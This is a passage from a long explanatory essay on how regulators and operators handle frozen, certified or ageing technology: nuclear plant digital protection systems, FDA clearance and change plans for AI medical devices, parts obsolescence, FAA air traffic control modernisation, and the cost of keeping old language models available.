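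Dorman's 2022 proposal went further by letting applicants use risk calculations to show that a shared failure was too small a danger to need a diverse backup, even in the most important systems. Suppose an accident is expected once in 10,000 years, and engineers can justify 1 in 1,000 as a pessimistic estimate of the chance that the software then fails. The software failure would add one severe accident in 10 million years, well below the increase of one in a million years that the NRC normally regards as very small. However, Dorman's staff would not accept a lower failure probability on the grounds that the software was well designed, because experience was too limited to put a number on that benefit.

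The commissioners approved the change in May 2023 and loosened it further. The staff had wanted to keep independent manual controls mandatory, but the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* lets an applicant propose an alternative if the plant is just as safe. Reviewers received matching instructions in May 2024.

In September 2025 the NRC published criteria for judging a *safety assurance case* for digital protection systems, the kind of explicit argument that Rushby found missing from aircraft software standards. Its researchers are also studying whether a systematic search for hazards could replace some diversity, according to the agency's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls Research*. The largest project has so far kept its diverse backup.

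### Replacing the controls at Limerick

That project is at Limerick, whose owner, Constellation, applied on 26 September 2022. The NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) dates the approval to 2 January 2026. In those three years and three months, Constellation sent 29 supplementary letters. One replaced the entire application because the company had accidentally included confidential information in the public version.

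The $167 million modernization puts the logic of five analog systems into one digital system. The five systems trip the reactor, close off pipes that could leak radioactive material, start emergency cooling, supply water when the reactor is isolated from its normal supply, and trip certain pumps, according to Constellation's *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply Risk Informed Completion Time* (2026). Four channels still measure reactor conditions and send the results to voting logic.

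With five systems on one platform, a single software error could disable more functions than before. Constellation therefore uses a separate control platform as a backup. This backup includes a Diverse Protection System and the equipment that acts if the control rods fail to go in (Schumacher, 2024, *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project*). The backup platform is not safety-grade, which the 1993 policy allowed.

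Even with the approval, Constellation must finish testing critical parts against earthquakes, harsh conditions and electromagnetic interference before restarting each reactor with the new system. It planned to install the equipment in phases while the reactors were shut down for refuelling, according to Constellation (2026). In a draft request from July 2026, the company still described installation as a future step. It also asked to regain some flexibility over how long a reactor may run with a protection channel out of service. It had given this up temporarily because the new equipment was so complex.

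Limerick therefore has no operating results yet, but the Oconee plant in South Carolina does. Duke Energy converted the control and protection systems of the plant's three reactors between 2011 and 2013, after an NRC review that took five years by the industry's account, and the plant has kept running. Several other plants, including Sequoyah and Diablo Canyon, had modernized parts of their protection systems by the mid-1990s, so Limerick stands out for replacing several systems at once rather than for going digital first.

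Florida Power & Light applied in July 2022 to replace the protection systems at Turkey Point, suspended the request eleven months later and withdrew it in June 2024. Its *Withdrawal of Turkey Point License Amendment Request 274* (2024) states only that the company had decided not to proceed for the time being. Comanche Peak in Texas is preparing a broader upgrade of 22 safety and non-safety subsystems, according to Hunton and Lawrie (2024) in *Integrated Operations for Nuclear*.

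### What the delay cost

Other countries adopted digital systems earlier than the United States. France has used computer-based reactor protection since the mid-1980s. Britain's Sizewell B, which opened in 1995, has a computer-based protection system backed up by a second system without software. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute also placed Japan, China, South Korea and Russia ahead of the United States. It blamed American rules and the small number of reactors the country had built since the 1970s.

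The second explanation probably accounts for much of the gap. A company building a new plant can install digital protection before loading fuel into the reactor. At an existing plant, engineers must fit the work into refuelling outages and update safety analyses written for the old equipment. Sizewell B also shows that a country can require diversity and still use software, though the requirement adds a second system to buy and maintain.

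Uncertainty about approval held some American plants back. Thomas and Scarola (2018) report in *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* that some operators deferred upgrades because of the common-cause problem and paid for costly engineering and maintenance to keep analog systems running. Connelly complained that the NRC gave its approval only after the factory had tested the finished equipment, when the operator had already spent much of the money. A company could therefore lose most of its investment if the NRC refused. The NRC has since created a route that allows earlier approval, but Idaho National Laboratory found that operators remained reluctant to be the first to use it.

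The delay reduced plants' electricity output and raised their maintenance costs. Connelly cited a historical analysis in which moving from analog to digital systems cut the *forced loss rate*, the share of output lost to unplanned problems, by 95%. Exelon had been upgrading water-supply controls at four plants since the 1990s, under lighter rules because the controls were not safety systems. At Duke's Catawba and McGuire plants, digital controls took over the tricky manual job of keeping the right water level in the steam generators at low power. Operators' mistakes in this job had sometimes tripped the reactor.

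The 95% figure comes from an operator that was lobbying for easier rules, and gains in ordinary controls may not carry over to protection systems, which are on standby most of the time. Even so, the savings could be large. Limerick's two reactors produce 2,317 megawatts in total. If control failures stopped one of them for 100 hours a year, it would lose about 116,000 megawatt-hours, worth $4.6 million at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour. Cutting those losses by 95% would save about $4.4 million a year.

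Unnecessary trips may also reduce safety, since each one disturbs the plant and relies on its cooling systems to work. But the analog systems were doing their main job adequately while operators waited, so the delay mostly caused lost output, extra maintenance and manual work. Caution did much less harm here than it did for small airplanes, where old rules kept safety equipment out of the cockpit.

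## Medical devices: approving a frozen version and planning its changes

The nuclear industry's caution mostly cost money, but the age of hospital technology affects patients directly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software, and judges most new ones by comparing them with a device already on sale.

### Comparison with an earlier device

The FDA has three main routes to market. *Premarket approval* is for high-risk devices such as pacemakers, and manufacturers must supply clinical evidence, often from trials. *De Novo* is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The most common route, called 510(k) after a section of the law, is for devices that are *substantially equivalent* to one already legally on sale (the *predicate*).

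A device is substantially equivalent if it has the same intended use as its predicate and is at least as safe and effective. Its technology may differ, as long as the differences don't raise new kinds of safety questions. Laboratory tests are often enough to show equivalence.

UpDoc is an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Its predicate, the existing device it was compared with, was an earlier insulin system called d-Nav. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the two have the same intended use, users and settings but support different lists of insulins. The company submitted software tests and a study of whether patients and doctors could use the app without dangerous mistakes. The FDA did not require a clinical study.

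A predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, in a chain that goes back decades. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces the ancestry of 77 meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015. The typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors across about seven generations, and one mesh had 165 ancestors.

Small differences can add up along such a chain. *Left to Their Own Devices* gives the example of a test, cleared in 2008, that identifies where in the body a cancer started. Its predicate was 2005 software for diagnosing autoimmune diseases, whose own predicate was a 1995 kit for detecting illegal drugs. All three used a computer to compare a sample with a database.

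In 2018 FDA officials said that nearly a fifth of 510(k) clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old. AI devices rely on much newer predicates. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that, among 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, 64.5% of predicates were themselves AI-based, and the predicates that companies reused had a median age of 1.4 years. At that pace, a chain of devices, each cleared against the one before, could reach seven generations in about ten years.

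The 510(k) route therefore compares new devices with old ones without keeping the old ones in use. It also uses the older device as the standard. If each generation were allowed to miss 2 percentage points more cases than its predicate, seven generations could lose 14 points, though no single comparison would look alarming. The predicate may also have been unsafe. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a predicate that was recalled. Equivalence partly credits a new device with its predicate's service record, although Ladkin and Littlewood would accept such a record only for the same version in the same conditions.

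Manufacturers also have to show that they developed their software carefully, usually by following the international standard IEC 62304, which has three safety classes. Class A software cannot contribute to an injury, Class B could contribute to a minor one, and Class C could contribute to serious injury or death. Higher classes need more detailed design records and testing, much like aviation's software levels. A safeguard outside the software, such as a circuit that physically limits a dose, can justify a lower class.

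### Why most AI devices are frozen

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Of these, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 1,230. The FDA authorised 335 of the devices in 2025, compared with 80 in 2019. The list is incomplete because the FDA identifies AI devices by the wording of their public summaries, as IntuitionLabs points out.

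Most of these devices are frozen models. The FDA's decision covers the version it reviewed, and a model that kept learning could drift from that version, as *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* notes. If each hospital's copy learned from its own patients, there would soon be hundreds of different models, and nobody would know which original test results still applied to each copy. Aviation regulators have started with frozen models for the same reason.

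Manufacturers must normally make a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. As with aircraft software, this discourages small improvements. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, petitioners complained to the FDA in 2025 that manufacturers often sell a reduced version of their radiology AI in the United States, cleared for only a few narrow tasks.

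There is often little evidence that freezing a device protects patients. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 AI devices were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Researchers had evaluated only three by outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. A model can be accurate on stored images without improving patients' health.

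### Approving changes before they happen

In 2019 the FDA proposed a way for manufacturers to avoid repeated submissions, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. A manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its submission, listing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without another submission. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA's final guidance for AI devices, applies to all three routes. The agency first published it in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

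Suppose a company sells a frozen model that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It tested the model on images from two makes of X-ray machine, but it expects hospitals to start buying a third make, whose images have a different contrast. Its plan would have three parts.

**The description of changes** lists each planned change and the performance it must reach. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Here the company plans one change. It will retrain the model on images from the third make, without altering the model's purpose, and the retrained model must find at least 90% of collapsed lungs on that make. The company also has to state when and where it will release the update, whether the update will install automatically, and what users must do.

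Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change* that the protocol covers data, retraining, testing and release. The test images must be separate from the training images and come from several hospitals with the right mix of patients. The company must state the purpose of retraining and what would trigger it.

Say the company tests the retrained model on 400 X-rays of collapsed lungs from the new machines, and the model finds 376 of them, or 94%. The margin of error is

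1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 400) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

so the true figure is probably at least 91.7%, and the model passes. If it had found 368, or 92%, the range would have extended down to 89.3%, and the model would have failed even though its score was above 90%. Retraining can also make a model worse at what it used to do well, so the company repeats the original tests on the two older makes and compares the results with those of the previous version.

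If a change fails its tests and the company cannot resolve the problem, the company must record the failure and not release the change. Baumhardt notes that the final guidance allows retesting when a failure can be resolved. Retesting is reasonable if a hospital mislabelled some images, but repeated attempts give a poor model more chances to pass by luck. A model that truly finds only 90% of cases has about a 2.5% chance of passing each test. With five attempts on fresh images, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 12%.

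**The impact assessment** compares the device with and without each change and weighs the benefits against the risks, including unintended bias. It also considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. In this example, hospitals with the new machines would benefit. But if only large city hospitals had bought them, the new training images might include few rural patients, and the model could get worse for them.

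Companies have begun to use such plans. Developers retrained Fibresolve, a frozen model that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, under a plan the FDA had authorised with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the update had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients it classifies correctly). The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was not worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

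A plan does not cover a new intended use, such as using the X-ray model to look for lung cancer, which would need its own submission. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan also cannot allow open-ended learning or unrestricted replacement of the model. The law firm Ropes & Gray says the FDA may accept some smaller changes to the approved uses, such as naming another machine that the software works with. Automatic updates are possible only within limits that the plan sets out. A company must get a changed plan authorised before using it, and a company that departs from its authorised plan risks having its product seized.

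Only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan for future changes. Preparing one takes a lot of work before the product earns any revenue, and Ropes & Gray doubted whether a plan would always make updates faster. Even so, a plan reduces the fixed cost of small changes.

### Generative AI

This system suits models with narrow outputs, such as a mark on an X-ray. A *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, can also fit if its output is narrow. In September 2026 the FDA cleared chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, reportedly among the first of its kind (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*).

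Generative AI can answer questions nobody anticipated, and its answers can differ each time. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a device that uses it. But UpDoc advertises its app, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models", according to the law firm Steptoe.

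The disagreement is probably about what the language model does. It talks with the patient, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose from the doctor's treatment plan. UpDoc's change plan allows new languages, insulin products and ways to enter data, but all must leave the fixed dosing logic in place. As in Sha's Simplex, a simple part that engineers can check makes the dangerous decision.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that give the generative model more responsibility. The FDA would assess these devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, first with standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, then by checking performance with real or simulated patients. The more independent the device and the more harm a wrong answer could do, the more evidence the FDA would expect, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). The discussion paper sets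 no policy. The FDA received more than 500 comments on it, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Old operating systems in hospitals

The MRI scanners that still ran Windows XP in 2017 were not unusual. In 2020 the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that 83% of the medical imaging devices it examined ran unsupported operating systems, a share 56% higher than in 2018, mainly because Microsoft had just ended support for Windows 7. A broader survey published in 2024 by Claroty, another security company, found that 14% of connected medical devices ran unsupported systems and 23% had at least one flaw that attackers were known to have exploited somewhere.

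The FBI warned hospitals in 2022 that 53% of their connected medical devices and other internet-connected equipment had known critical vulnerabilities. It noted that medical hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years, long after support for its software ends. These figures measure exposure, not injuries to patients. An attacker usually has to get into the hospital's network first, and hospitals can reduce the risk by isolating old devices on a separate part of the network.

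The 2022 law that authorised change plans also added section 524B to the main US law on medical devices. This section requires manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet to have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. They must supply updates on a regular schedule, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. They must also give the FDA a list of the device's software components, so that they can quickly tell whether a newly discovered flaw in a common component affects the device.

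These duties apply to submissions made since 29 March 2023. They do not cover a scanner that a hospital bought in 2015 unless its manufacturer makes a new submission for a change, and that scanner could still be in use in the 2030s.

Researchers are finding software flaws much faster. By mid-November, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so the total overstates the danger. But that is still about 1,400 flaws, and a device whose manufacturer no longer issues updates remains vulnerable to any that affect it.

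A manufacturer can freeze a device's medical function and still update the operating system beneath it. The FDA generally does not require a new submission for changes made only to improve security. But the manufacturer must still pay to check that the device works as before, and it may no longer sell that product. Much of the harm from unpatched devices therefore comes from weak incentives to maintain them rather than from the approval rules.

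### When patients change and the model does not

A frozen model can become less useful even if its software works perfectly. Suppose a model correctly identifies 90% of patients who have a disease and 90% of those who don't. If 10% of patients have the disease, the model flags 9 sick and 9 healthy people in every 100, so half of its alarms are right. If the share of patients with the disease falls to 2%, the model flags 1.8 sick and 9.8 healthy people in every 100, so only about 16% of its alarms are right and doctors may reasonably start to ignore them.

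*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) reports a more severe decline. Its models were trained on records from intensive care patients at a Boston hospital to predict which patients would die and how long they would stay. Researchers usually mix patients from all years when they split such data for training and testing, which hides any change over time. Nestor and colleagues obtained the year of each patient's care, so they could train models on earlier patients and test them on later ones.

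They scored the models by how often a model rated a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With one common type of model, the score for predicting deaths fell by 0.29 after the hospital changed its record-keeping system in 2008, enough to turn a good score of 0.85 into 0.56. The score for predicting length of stay fell by 0.10.

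Much of the damage came from the new system recording the same medical facts differently. When the researchers grouped the raw entries into medical concepts, such as heart rate, the losses shrank to 0.06 and 0.03. These were research models at one hospital, and a change in database codes would not affect an X-ray model. Still, the study shows that a model can fail because of an administrative decision by people who may not know that it depends on their database.

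A model can also decline in a way that is easier to miss. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) trained seven models on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 to predict sudden kidney damage, then tracked their performance over the next nine years. The models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. This would have misled a doctor who relied on the stated percentage to decide on treatment, though a hospital that used the models only to decide whom to examine first might not have noticed.

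### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues that a study before release tests only one version of a model on one group of patients, months before anyone uses it. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software cleared, recommends that companies spend less on such studies and much more on monitoring after release. The FDA asked in its discussion paper whether to make this trade for generative AI. Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant in practice to accept monitoring in place of evidence before release.

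Monitoring is slower than its supporters suggest, because somebody has to find out what the right answers were. Suppose doctors recheck 200 X-rays a month and 20 of them show a collapsed lung. If the model's detection rate falls from 95% to 90%, the expected number of misses rises from one a month to two, which is easily mistaken for bad luck. The difference would be clearer after a year, at 12 expected misses against 24, but the model would have been reading patients' X-rays throughout. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors are responsible for keeping products working well but "that's not always happening".

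Monitoring results are also easier to interpret when the model is frozen. If a frozen model's accuracy falls, its patients or surroundings must have changed. If a continuously learning model gets worse, the cause could also be something it learned, and there may be no tested version to restore. The evidence for a frozen model can become outdated, but continuous learning does not solve this problem, because the original tests no longer describe the model in use.

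It is better to freeze each version, check it regularly, and replace it with another tested version when the conditions of use change, as a change plan allows. How often a model needs checking or replacing depends on its task. Bones and lungs look much the same from one decade to the next, so an X-ray model may need attention only when hospitals buy new machines. A model that reads hospital records may need checking after every change to the database.

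This works only if the manufacturer controls the model. If a company builds a device on another firm's language model, that firm may change the model without warning or retire it. The FDA's discussion paper raises the problem of unannounced changes and proposes that model developers could confidentially file information with the agency, including promises to announce updates. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate now for the right to keep using a fixed version.

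## Keeping an old product in production

A contract can give a customer the right to a fixed version of a product, but someone still has to make or run it, and the price can rise steeply once most other customers have left. Obsolescence usually begins when customers switch to other products, even though the old one still works as well as ever.

### How a part becomes expensive

A chip production line costs roughly the same to run whether it makes many chips or few. If it costs $10 million a year and makes 10 million chips, each chip has to cover $1 of that cost. If phone makers switch to a newer design and the line makes only 10,000 chips for aircraft and power stations, each has to cover $1,000. Most manufacturers close the line long before that point. The remaining buyers have little say in the decision. Even the US Department of Defense is a minor customer compared with the commercial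 electronics industry, according to AcqNotes' *Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages*.

The DoD has unusually good figures on what happens next. The Defense Standardization Program Office (2015) analysed a survey in which 28 organisations described how they had dealt with 4,562 cases of parts that were going out of production. Mandelbaum and Patterson (2022), in *New DMSMS Resolutions*, updated the average costs (DMSMS is the department's abbreviation for losing a supplier or material):

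| Remedy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|
| Use another part that already has approval | $1,179 |
| Buy enough parts for the product's remaining life | $5,999 |
| Pay a supplier to continue production or support | $29,197 |
| Repair or salvage old parts | $74,524 |
| Find a new manufacturer, using the original technical data | $301,967 |
| Redevelop the part without that data | $1,915,676 |
| Replace the whole system | $11,792,758 |

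A lifetime purchase looks cheap partly because the survey's analysts left out the price of the parts. The buyer also has to guess how long the product will stay in use. An operator with 200 machines, each needing a new part every ten years, would buy 400 parts to last 20 years. If it kept the machines for 30 years, it would be 200 parts short, and no factory would be making them.

Losing the technical data makes a replacement part about six times as expensive. Mandelbaum and Patterson call their figures for these two remedies preliminary, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance in the sample.

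Most cases are cheap to resolve, and a few account for nearly all the spending. In the 2015 figures, an already approved part solved about a third of the cases, at a total cost of less than $2 million. About 1% of cases, or roughly 46, required a new system, and at $10.3 million each they would have cost about $470 million. The DoD guidebook *Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages* therefore urges managers to look for problems early, while the cheap remedies are still available.

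### Paying to keep a factory open

Radiation-hardened chips have so few buyers that the US government has repeatedly helped pay for the factories that make them. In the 2000s, defence money helped Honeywell and BAE Systems re-equip their production lines for hardened chips. In 2019 the Department of Defense agreed to invest up to $170 million in SkyWater, a contract chip maker in Minnesota, largely so that it could produce hardened 90-nanometre chips. Commercial factories had introduced 90-nanometre manufacturing about 15 years earlier.

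The *trusted foundry* programme, begun in 2004, was meant to supply the military with advanced chips from a factory that would not leak or tamper with its designs. It depended on IBM for the most advanced chips. IBM's chip manufacturing was losing money, and the DoD's orders, though important to national security, did not bring in enough to change that. In 2015 IBM paid GlobalFoundries, which was owned by an Abu Dhabi state investment company, $1.5 billion to take over the business. The DoD then had to make new arrangements with a foreign-owned supplier.

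The US government still commissions products that the market does not supply. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *The quest for commercial-performance electronics in space* describes a US Space Force project to develop hardened memory chips, because commercial memory cannot withstand the radiation and temperatures that military systems face. Many of those systems must also use chips made in the United States.

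A cheaper approach is to share a factory with mass-market products. Magics Technologies, a Belgian company, designs radiation-resistant circuits and has ordinary commercial factories make them, so its customers don't have to pay for a whole production line. But they depend on the factory to keep offering that manufacturing process, which it will do only as long as larger customers want it.

### Parts for nuclear plants

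Nuclear plants have the same problem with analog controls. Thomas and Scarola found that plants were struggling with fewer suppliers, fewer spare parts and less technical support. Suppliers of other nuclear-grade parts had become scarce too. By an often-repeated industry count, the number of American holders of the main certificate for making nuclear components fell from about 900 in the 1980s to around 200 by the late 2000s, after orders for new reactors dried up.

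Plants get around the shortage through *commercial-grade dedication*, in which a plant or a specialist firm buys an ordinary industrial part and gathers evidence that it is fit for safety use. For a relay, engineers first list the *critical characteristics*, the properties it needs to do its safety job, such as how fast it switches and whether it works during an earthquake. They can then test the relays, inspect the manufacturer's quality controls, watch the relays being made, or partly rely on the manufacturer's record.

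Suppose an industrial relay costs $50 and the engineering and testing cost $20,000. Each relay would cost $250 in a batch of 100, but more than $10,000 if a plant needed only two. Plants can save money by sharing the engineering and testing.

The commercial manufacturer has no duty to tell nuclear customers when it changes the design. In 2016 the NRC warned plants about a type of timing relay that its manufacturer had redesigned around a programmable chip. The firms dedicating the relay for nuclear use had missed the change. Thomas and Scarola class such devices as digital, because their logic comes from a software development process and can contain the same kinds of defect as software. A plant replacing an old relay could therefore have unknowingly introduced the shared software faults that regulators worry about.

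Replacing the controls altogether costs far more. A 2012 article in Nuclear Engineering International, whose author's company sells monitoring equipment to the industry, estimated that replacing the main safety systems with digital ones cost about $100 million per reactor. The replacement at Oconee's three reactors cost about $300 million, much of it for the first. Some in the industry quoted $25 million per reactor, but the author thought this possible only if a large operator bought for its whole fleet at once and did much of the work itself.

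The article also gave a financial reason for keeping old protection systems, which is that replacing them rarely adds to profits. It estimated an 80% chance that an American plant would replace its main control systems within ten years, but only a 50% chance that it would replace its protection system. Even the 50% estimate now looks optimistic, because the article reported a consensus that the "floodgates" for replacements would open around 2015, but the NRC did not approve the larger replacement at Limerick until January 2026.

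### When older chips run short

An old product can also become scarce because of events in other markets. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers cancelled chip orders, and chip makers gave the freed capacity to makers of consumer electronics. Demand for cars recovered sooner than expected, but the carmakers now had to wait behind other customers. Many of the scarce chips were older types, and chip makers had little reason to build factories for them. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage cost carmakers $210 billion in lost sales in 2021.

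In 2025 a political dispute disrupted the supply of simple chips, often costing a few cents each, from Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner. That autumn the Dutch government took control of the company's main decisions, and China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Honda halted production at a factory in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. A carmaker can't easily swap even a cheap chip, because it has to test and approve the replacement.

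The current memory shortage comes from data centres buying memory for AI. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available capacity, according to the market researcher IDC (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). Manufacturers had planned to wind down DDR4, the generation before the current standard for PCs, but by June 2026 they were restarting production (Roach and Alcorn, *Production of DDR4 memory and motherboards is restarting amid unprecedented memory shortages*, 2026).

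The shortage has even reached DDR2, a memory standard from 2003. Its contract prices rose by 55 to 60% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the market researcher TrendForce (Popa, 2026, *The AI memory crisis just hit DDR2, a standard from 2003*). TrendForce expected another 40% rise in the third quarter (James, 2026, *2003-era DDR2 memory prices jump up to 60%*), which would more than double the price in six months. Hardware makers who could not get newer memory had started designing products around older memory, so its longtime users faced new competition for it.

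The memory shortage has also raised prices in the car industry. Morales (2026), in *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars*, reports that the Chinese manufacturer BYD raised the price of its driver-assistance systems by 20%. Han (2026), in *Memory shortages deepen as suppliers turn to long-term contracts*, reports that memory makers are pushing customers towards long-term contracts, and that industrial equipment is among the products affected. Such contracts favour customers who can commit to large volumes, which makers of certified equipment seldom can.

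### Air traffic control after decades of delay

On 28 April 2025, the controllers in Philadelphia who guide aircraft into Newark, one of New York's main airports, lost radar and radio contact for up to 90 seconds. Another outage of about 90 seconds followed on 9 May. Old copper telephone lines were part of the problem. Several controllers took trauma leave after the first outage, and United Airlines cut 35 daily flights at Newark.

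Newark's problems were part of a national backlog. The FAA rated 51 of its 138 air traffic systems unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable. The causes included missing parts and a shortage of people who understood the old technology, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026).

The FAA has been trying to modernise since the 1980s. Its previous programme, NextGen, began in 2003, cost more than $36 billion and achieved about 16% of its expected benefits, according to AVweb's *What Happened?*. The government announced a new programme in May 2025, and Congress gave it $12.5 billion that July. The FAA plans to finish the first phase, which covers radios, radar and network connections, by December 2028. The FAA would then have replaced the voice radios nine years earlier than previously planned.

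By May 2026 the FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 copper connections with fibre-optic cable. But the radar programme had completed only 1.6% of its installations when its end date slipped to September 2028, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Radar System Upgrade Schedule Slips Two Months*. GAO found that the FAA had no reliable estimate of the programme's full cost and was running the first phase from 11,389 separate project schedules. Different teams were therefore planning work at the same sites, generally without coordinating to limit disruption to controllers.

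On 13 November 2026, a problem during the FAA's switch from copper to fibre led it to hold departures nationwide for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. L3Harris, which runs the FAA's network, had installed a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of the switch. The router began sending about 1,000 connection requests every four to five seconds, which may have overwhelmed older equipment, according to *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026). The problem affected both the main and backup lines, and radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic.

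The companies and the FAA disagree about the cause. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, while the new router's manufacturer believed its router had worked as the installer configured it, according to ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide* (2026). The head of the FAA told Congress that the new router had been connected to a flawed fibre line, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026).

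Technicians had installed the same devices at least 68 times without trouble, but that record was much weaker than it sounded. By the rule of three, 68 clean installations show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 23 would fail. Each installation also put new equipment next to a different mix of old equipment. Afterwards the FAA paused router installations nationwide (Revell, 2026, *FAA pauses router installations nationwide after tech issue caused Friday's ground stop*), which keeps the remaining old lines in service longer.

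The FAA said it needed another $20 billion, according to Washington Examiner's *FAA says air traffic control overhaul needs additional $20 billion* (2026), and after the ground stop the transportation secretary nearly doubled the funding request to $50 billion. Much of that expense comes from the delay in replacing old systems, because the FAA now has to rush dozens of replacements at once while keeping the old systems running for up to 45,000 flights a day.

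### What it costs to keep an old language model

Unlike any of these parts, a model's weights, the parameters that training produces, can be copied perfectly by anyone who has them. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Its owner never needs to stock a lifetime supply.

An old model needs expensive chips to run. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic says it retires old models because the cost and complexity of offering them rise "roughly linearly" with their number. One reader of a blog post about those commitments doubted this, since OpenAI offered about a hundred models. Another thought most of the cost came from answering millions of users.

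Both views fit a simple formula. If a company offers m models and answers q requests, then

cost ≈ F × m + v × q

where F is the cost of keeping one model ready and v is the cost of each answer. Suppose a provider keeps four servers ready for an old model, each with eight AI chips that rent for $3 an hour. That comes to about $840,000 a year, even if nobody uses the model. For a popular model, F is a small part of the bill, but for a model with few users it is most of it. A provider could reduce F by loading the model only when enough work had accumulated. That would annoy someone chatting with it, but a researcher waiting for a forecast might not mind.

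**Hardware and software.** Developers can move a model's weights to newer chips, whereas moving the RAD750's design to a modern factory would be a major engineering project. But the same weights can give slightly different results on different hardware or software, because the computer may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. If a regulator had approved the complete system, as the FAA does with multicore processors, each move would require at least some new testing. Keeping the original software avoids this, but its security flaws accumulate, as they did on hospital scanners running Windows XP.

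**Security.** As with a frozen medical device, a provider can fix the surrounding software without changing the model. *Jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, are harder to deal with. The provider can add filters to block them, but retraining the model would create a new version, and the provider would have to renew the evidence for it.

The biggest difference between a frozen model and an old chip is that the model's knowledge stops at a certain date. A RAD750 adds numbers as correctly as it did in 2005, but a model trained in 2024 has no information about who won an election in 2026. Supplying recent documents with each question helps, and may be enough for a few years. Eventually the model will need to be replaced because it lacks recent science or an up-to-date picture of the world.

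The cost of a successor model varies widely. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. As with the chip factory, the cost per user depends on how many people share it. A $50 million training run every two years would cost $25 a year per user with a million users, and $2,500 with 10,000. The tier's developers would also have to compete for computing power with companies training the leading models, much as makers of older equipment now compete with data centres for memory.

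### How soon developers retire their models

Certified products stay on the market for decades, but language models rarely last two years. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026. By one count in 2026, Anthropic had retired eight models within twelve months.

The closest precedent for the proposed tier is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model to date. Its ability came mainly from more pretraining, followed by conventional tuning, without the outcome-based training behind reasoning models. In April, OpenAI told software developers that they would lose access in July because the newer GPT-4.1 did similar or better work on many tasks at a much lower price, $2 per million input tokens against $75 for GPT-4.5. ChatGPT's highest-paying subscribers could still use GPT-4.5, but companies that had built products on it had three months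 to switch to another model.

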